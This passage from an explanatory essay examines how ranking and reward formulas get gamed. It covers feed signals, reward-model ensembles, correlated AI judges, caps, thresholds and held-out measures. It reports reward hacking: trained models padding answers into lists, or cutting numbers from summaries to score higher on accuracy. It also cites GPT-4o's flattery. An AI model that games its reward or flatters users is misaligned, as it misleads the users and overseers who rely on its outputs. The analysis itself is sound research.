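| After optimising the first three fully | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |

If the system pursues only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern for every pair of the four goals. They prove that if optimisation converges, everything the formula leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Under fairly general conditions, if that level is low enough, total value ends up arbitrarily low, whatever the formula includes.

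Adding diversity as a third signal helps the total in the table, which ends at 17.3, above its starting value, but well-being still falls to 0. All the harm comes from the last stage of optimisation, so a system that stopped halfway would have done well with only two signals. A real feed may never be optimised nearly as far as the final rows, and its goals may conflict less than they do in the model, because a video can be both enjoyable and good for the viewer.

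### Evidence from Facebook's feed

The best field evidence that varied signals help over time comes from a two-year test at Facebook. Users whose ranking left out some quality terms were more active at first but less active by the end. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the terms against clickbait and pages full of adverts made the most difference, so the extra signals helped most where a click is a particularly poor guide to value.

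Like other holdback comparisons, the test couldn't measure how publishers responded, so it doesn't show that the quality terms were hard to game. It also didn't compare many signals with one, since both groups' formulas had many terms.

Facebook's quality signals come from unusually varied sources. They have included scores from professional raters, the range of people who engage with a source, the volume of organic traffic a website receives and its PageRank, which depends on the links it gets from other sites. A publisher that is good at attracting clicks on Facebook can't easily produce search traffic and links from elsewhere too. Signals like these probably share fewer errors than ten predictions made from the same records of likes and comments.

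A second Facebook result, from 2022, comes closer to testing an added signal against a separate measure. The company trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from users tapping the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. Answers to the "worth your time" survey question, which the new signal did not use, improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. But people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so a small organised group could have a large influence on the signal once it learned that negative reactions counted.

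### Combining reward models

Chatbot developers have tested combinations of signals more directly. A reward model predicts how people would rate a chatbot's reply, so it plays the same role in training as a survey model does in a feed. Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only their random starting points and the order of the training examples. A much larger model stood in for the human raters, so the researchers could see the "true" score of every reply. In some tests, they mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to imitate disagreement between people.

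When a system chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, the ensembles' final true score was about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean data and about 75% higher with mislabelled data. With mislabelled data, averaging the five models' scores still led to over-optimisation, meaning that the true score fell as selection became stricter. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented this, as did subtracting points when the models disagreed. Under full training, which puts more pressure on the scores than selection does, these two rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

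Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. To make some of their ensembles more varied, they trained five language models from scratch. An AI judge compared the summaries each method chose with those of the original model. It preferred the chosen summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one language model and 90% with an ensemble built on five.

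The varied ensemble still had faults that its members shared. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, just as all three signals in the first table gave the trick an extra 3 points. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum performed worse overall than the other rules, which differed only slightly from one another.

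These experiments used models that are now old and small. Later researchers have made ensembles need less computation or made them more varied, and *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys methods such as giving the members a shared core or averaging their internal settings. But *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the earlier conclusion that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it unless they have extra information about unusual replies.

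Using models from different companies doesn't remove the overlap either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, to judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people gave. The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. In two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

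The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for averaged errors implies that the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and that no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of those mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But nobody was trying to fool the panel, and training a system to win its approval would favour exactly the cases where all nine were wrong.

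Afrin and Shihab tested a panel under some optimisation pressure. A small AI model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and scores from five reward models were used to choose one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the best single model's score gave a correct answer for 9 problems, compared with 12 for the average of all five scores and 13 for the lowest of the five. The differences between ways of combining the scores are too small to mean anything. Across every possible panel, five models beat single ones by about 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 6 points. The panel was much better at reducing exaggerated scores than at finding correct answers.

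### How a longer formula can fail

Value functions usually add signals together, so a high score on one makes up for low scores on the others. A gamer therefore needs to raise only the signal that gives the most points for the least effort. Advocates of combined signals often say that a gamer would have to beat all of them, which is true when the overall score is the lowest of the signals rather than their sum. Adding a signal to a sum can even help the gamer, if the new signal is easier to raise than the old ones and has a substantial weight.

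Retention also strongly influences the weights. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often want weights that maximise long-term retention. Such weights would give little influence to a signal that benefited users without bringing them back. Several participants at their workshop thought that longer, more effortful actions did more for retention, so that a long comment would count for more than a short one. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula favoured actions of that kind, including insults.

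It is difficult to estimate how much weight each signal should get. Experiments have to be large and long, so companies can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Records of past behaviour offer more data, but people who comment a lot differ in many other ways from those who don't, and it is hard to separate the effect of commenting from those differences.

A formula with hundreds of terms also makes failures harder to trace. Each of the changes behind GPT-4o's flattery had looked beneficial on its own. With 10 terms there are 45 pairs that might interact badly, and with 300 there are 44,850, more than any company could test. Complexity makes the formula harder for outsiders to work out, but content makers can game it without understanding it, by posting many variations and copying whichever does best.

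### Caps and thresholds

A cap limits how much any one signal can contribute. If each score in the first table is capped at 3, the worthless video with one gamed signal falls from an average of 3 to 1, below the honest video's 2. The good video with one faulty reading gets 2.3, above both. The cap has no effect on the trick that adds 3 to everything. It also hides differences among the best videos, because a deserved 9 counts the same as a 3.

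Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms have limited each user's influence by capping or normalising the signals they take from buttons such as "report" and "block". Under one simple form of normalising, if an account reports 200 posts a day, each report would count for a two-hundredth of a normal one. This restrains a single angry user more than a group with many accounts, so some platforms have also explored scoring how far to trust each user.

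A threshold sets a minimum score on a signal, and how far an item exceeds it makes no difference. Suppose a video must score at least 1 on every signal before the system ranks it by its average. In the first table, this rule removes the video with one gamed signal and puts the good video above the honest one, so it does better than either the average or the minimum alone. The rule would have failed if the faulty reading had been 0 instead of 1.

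A threshold removes the reward for extreme tricks, because nobody gains from pushing a score far above it. But makers just below it have a strong reason to game the signal, and those above it have no reason to improve. In Community Notes, the notes just short of the required score were the easiest to push into view. The fixed bonus that Bakhshi and colleagues tested at Meta combines a threshold with a cap, but they did not compare it with an ordinary weighted term for long enough to show whether makers behaved differently. No published field test seems to have made that comparison.

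### Changing the questions

Platforms can also change the signals before people learn to game them. Suppose a video maker needs 100 hours to learn how to game one survey question, and the trick then saves 20 hours of work a month. The trick is worth learning if the question stays the same for a year, because it saves 240 hours, but not if the question changes every three months, because it then saves only 60. Making better videos is worthwhile under any sensible question, so changing the questions favours makers who do that.

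In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model, total value can keep rising if the designers revise the formula at regular intervals in response to the current state of the feed, because each revision can bring back whatever the last one neglected. To do this, the designers need some way of seeing what the formula leaves out. Milli and colleagues mention regular updating as a common response to gaming, but cite research showing that it isn't always the best one.

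Rotating questions leaves fewer answers to each one. If five questions shared the 20 or so answers that a Kuaishou video with 200,000 views would collect, each would get about four. Changing a question also breaks the record that staff would use to see whether a measure is decaying, unless they keep asking a small group the old question. If all the questions reward the same quality, such as how confident the presenter sounds, a trick that works on one will also work on the others.

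### Keeping some measures out of the formula

Comparing signals can reveal some errors but not those they all share, as Afrin and Shihab prove. If every signal rated tearful videos one point too high, the platform would see the same scores as if those videos really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores could tell the two cases apart. Disagreement between signals is therefore an unreliable measure of error, because it can be high when the errors cancel out and low when every signal makes the same error. The rule that subtracts points for disagreement fails for the same reason.

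If the signals in a formula share an error, detecting it requires a measure from outside the formula. X uses such a measure for Community Notes, comparing each note's score with ratings it has solicited. For a feed, the outside measure might be a survey of users' regret some days later or an expert assessment of accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab show that errors in the outside measure can mislead too. Comparing the signals with a noisy regret survey makes them look as though they share an error even when they don't. Using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this in principle, because only a real shared error shows up against both. The two should work in different ways, as a survey and a factual check do. In practice, it may be hard to find two that agree. Two AI judges that Afrin and Shihab kept out of their panels had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended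 questions, where they would have given conflicting advice about which answers were good.

A held-out measure also stops being held out if people use it to choose between versions. Suppose engineers try 10 equally good versions of a ranking and release the one with the lowest reported regret. Luck alone would make the winner look about one and a half standard errors better than it is. Repeating this every fortnight would steadily favour designs that discourage people from reporting regret. This effect is weaker if staff use the survey only to reject clearly worse versions, and weaker still if they look at it only a few times a year and collect new answers each time.

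Keeping a measure held out is hard, because it protects people only if it affects decisions. Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't delay the launch. A company could commit in advance to delaying a launch if the held-out measure falls by a stated amount, and ask people outside the ranking team to run the survey. The ranking team would then have less opportunity to change the question or explain away the result.
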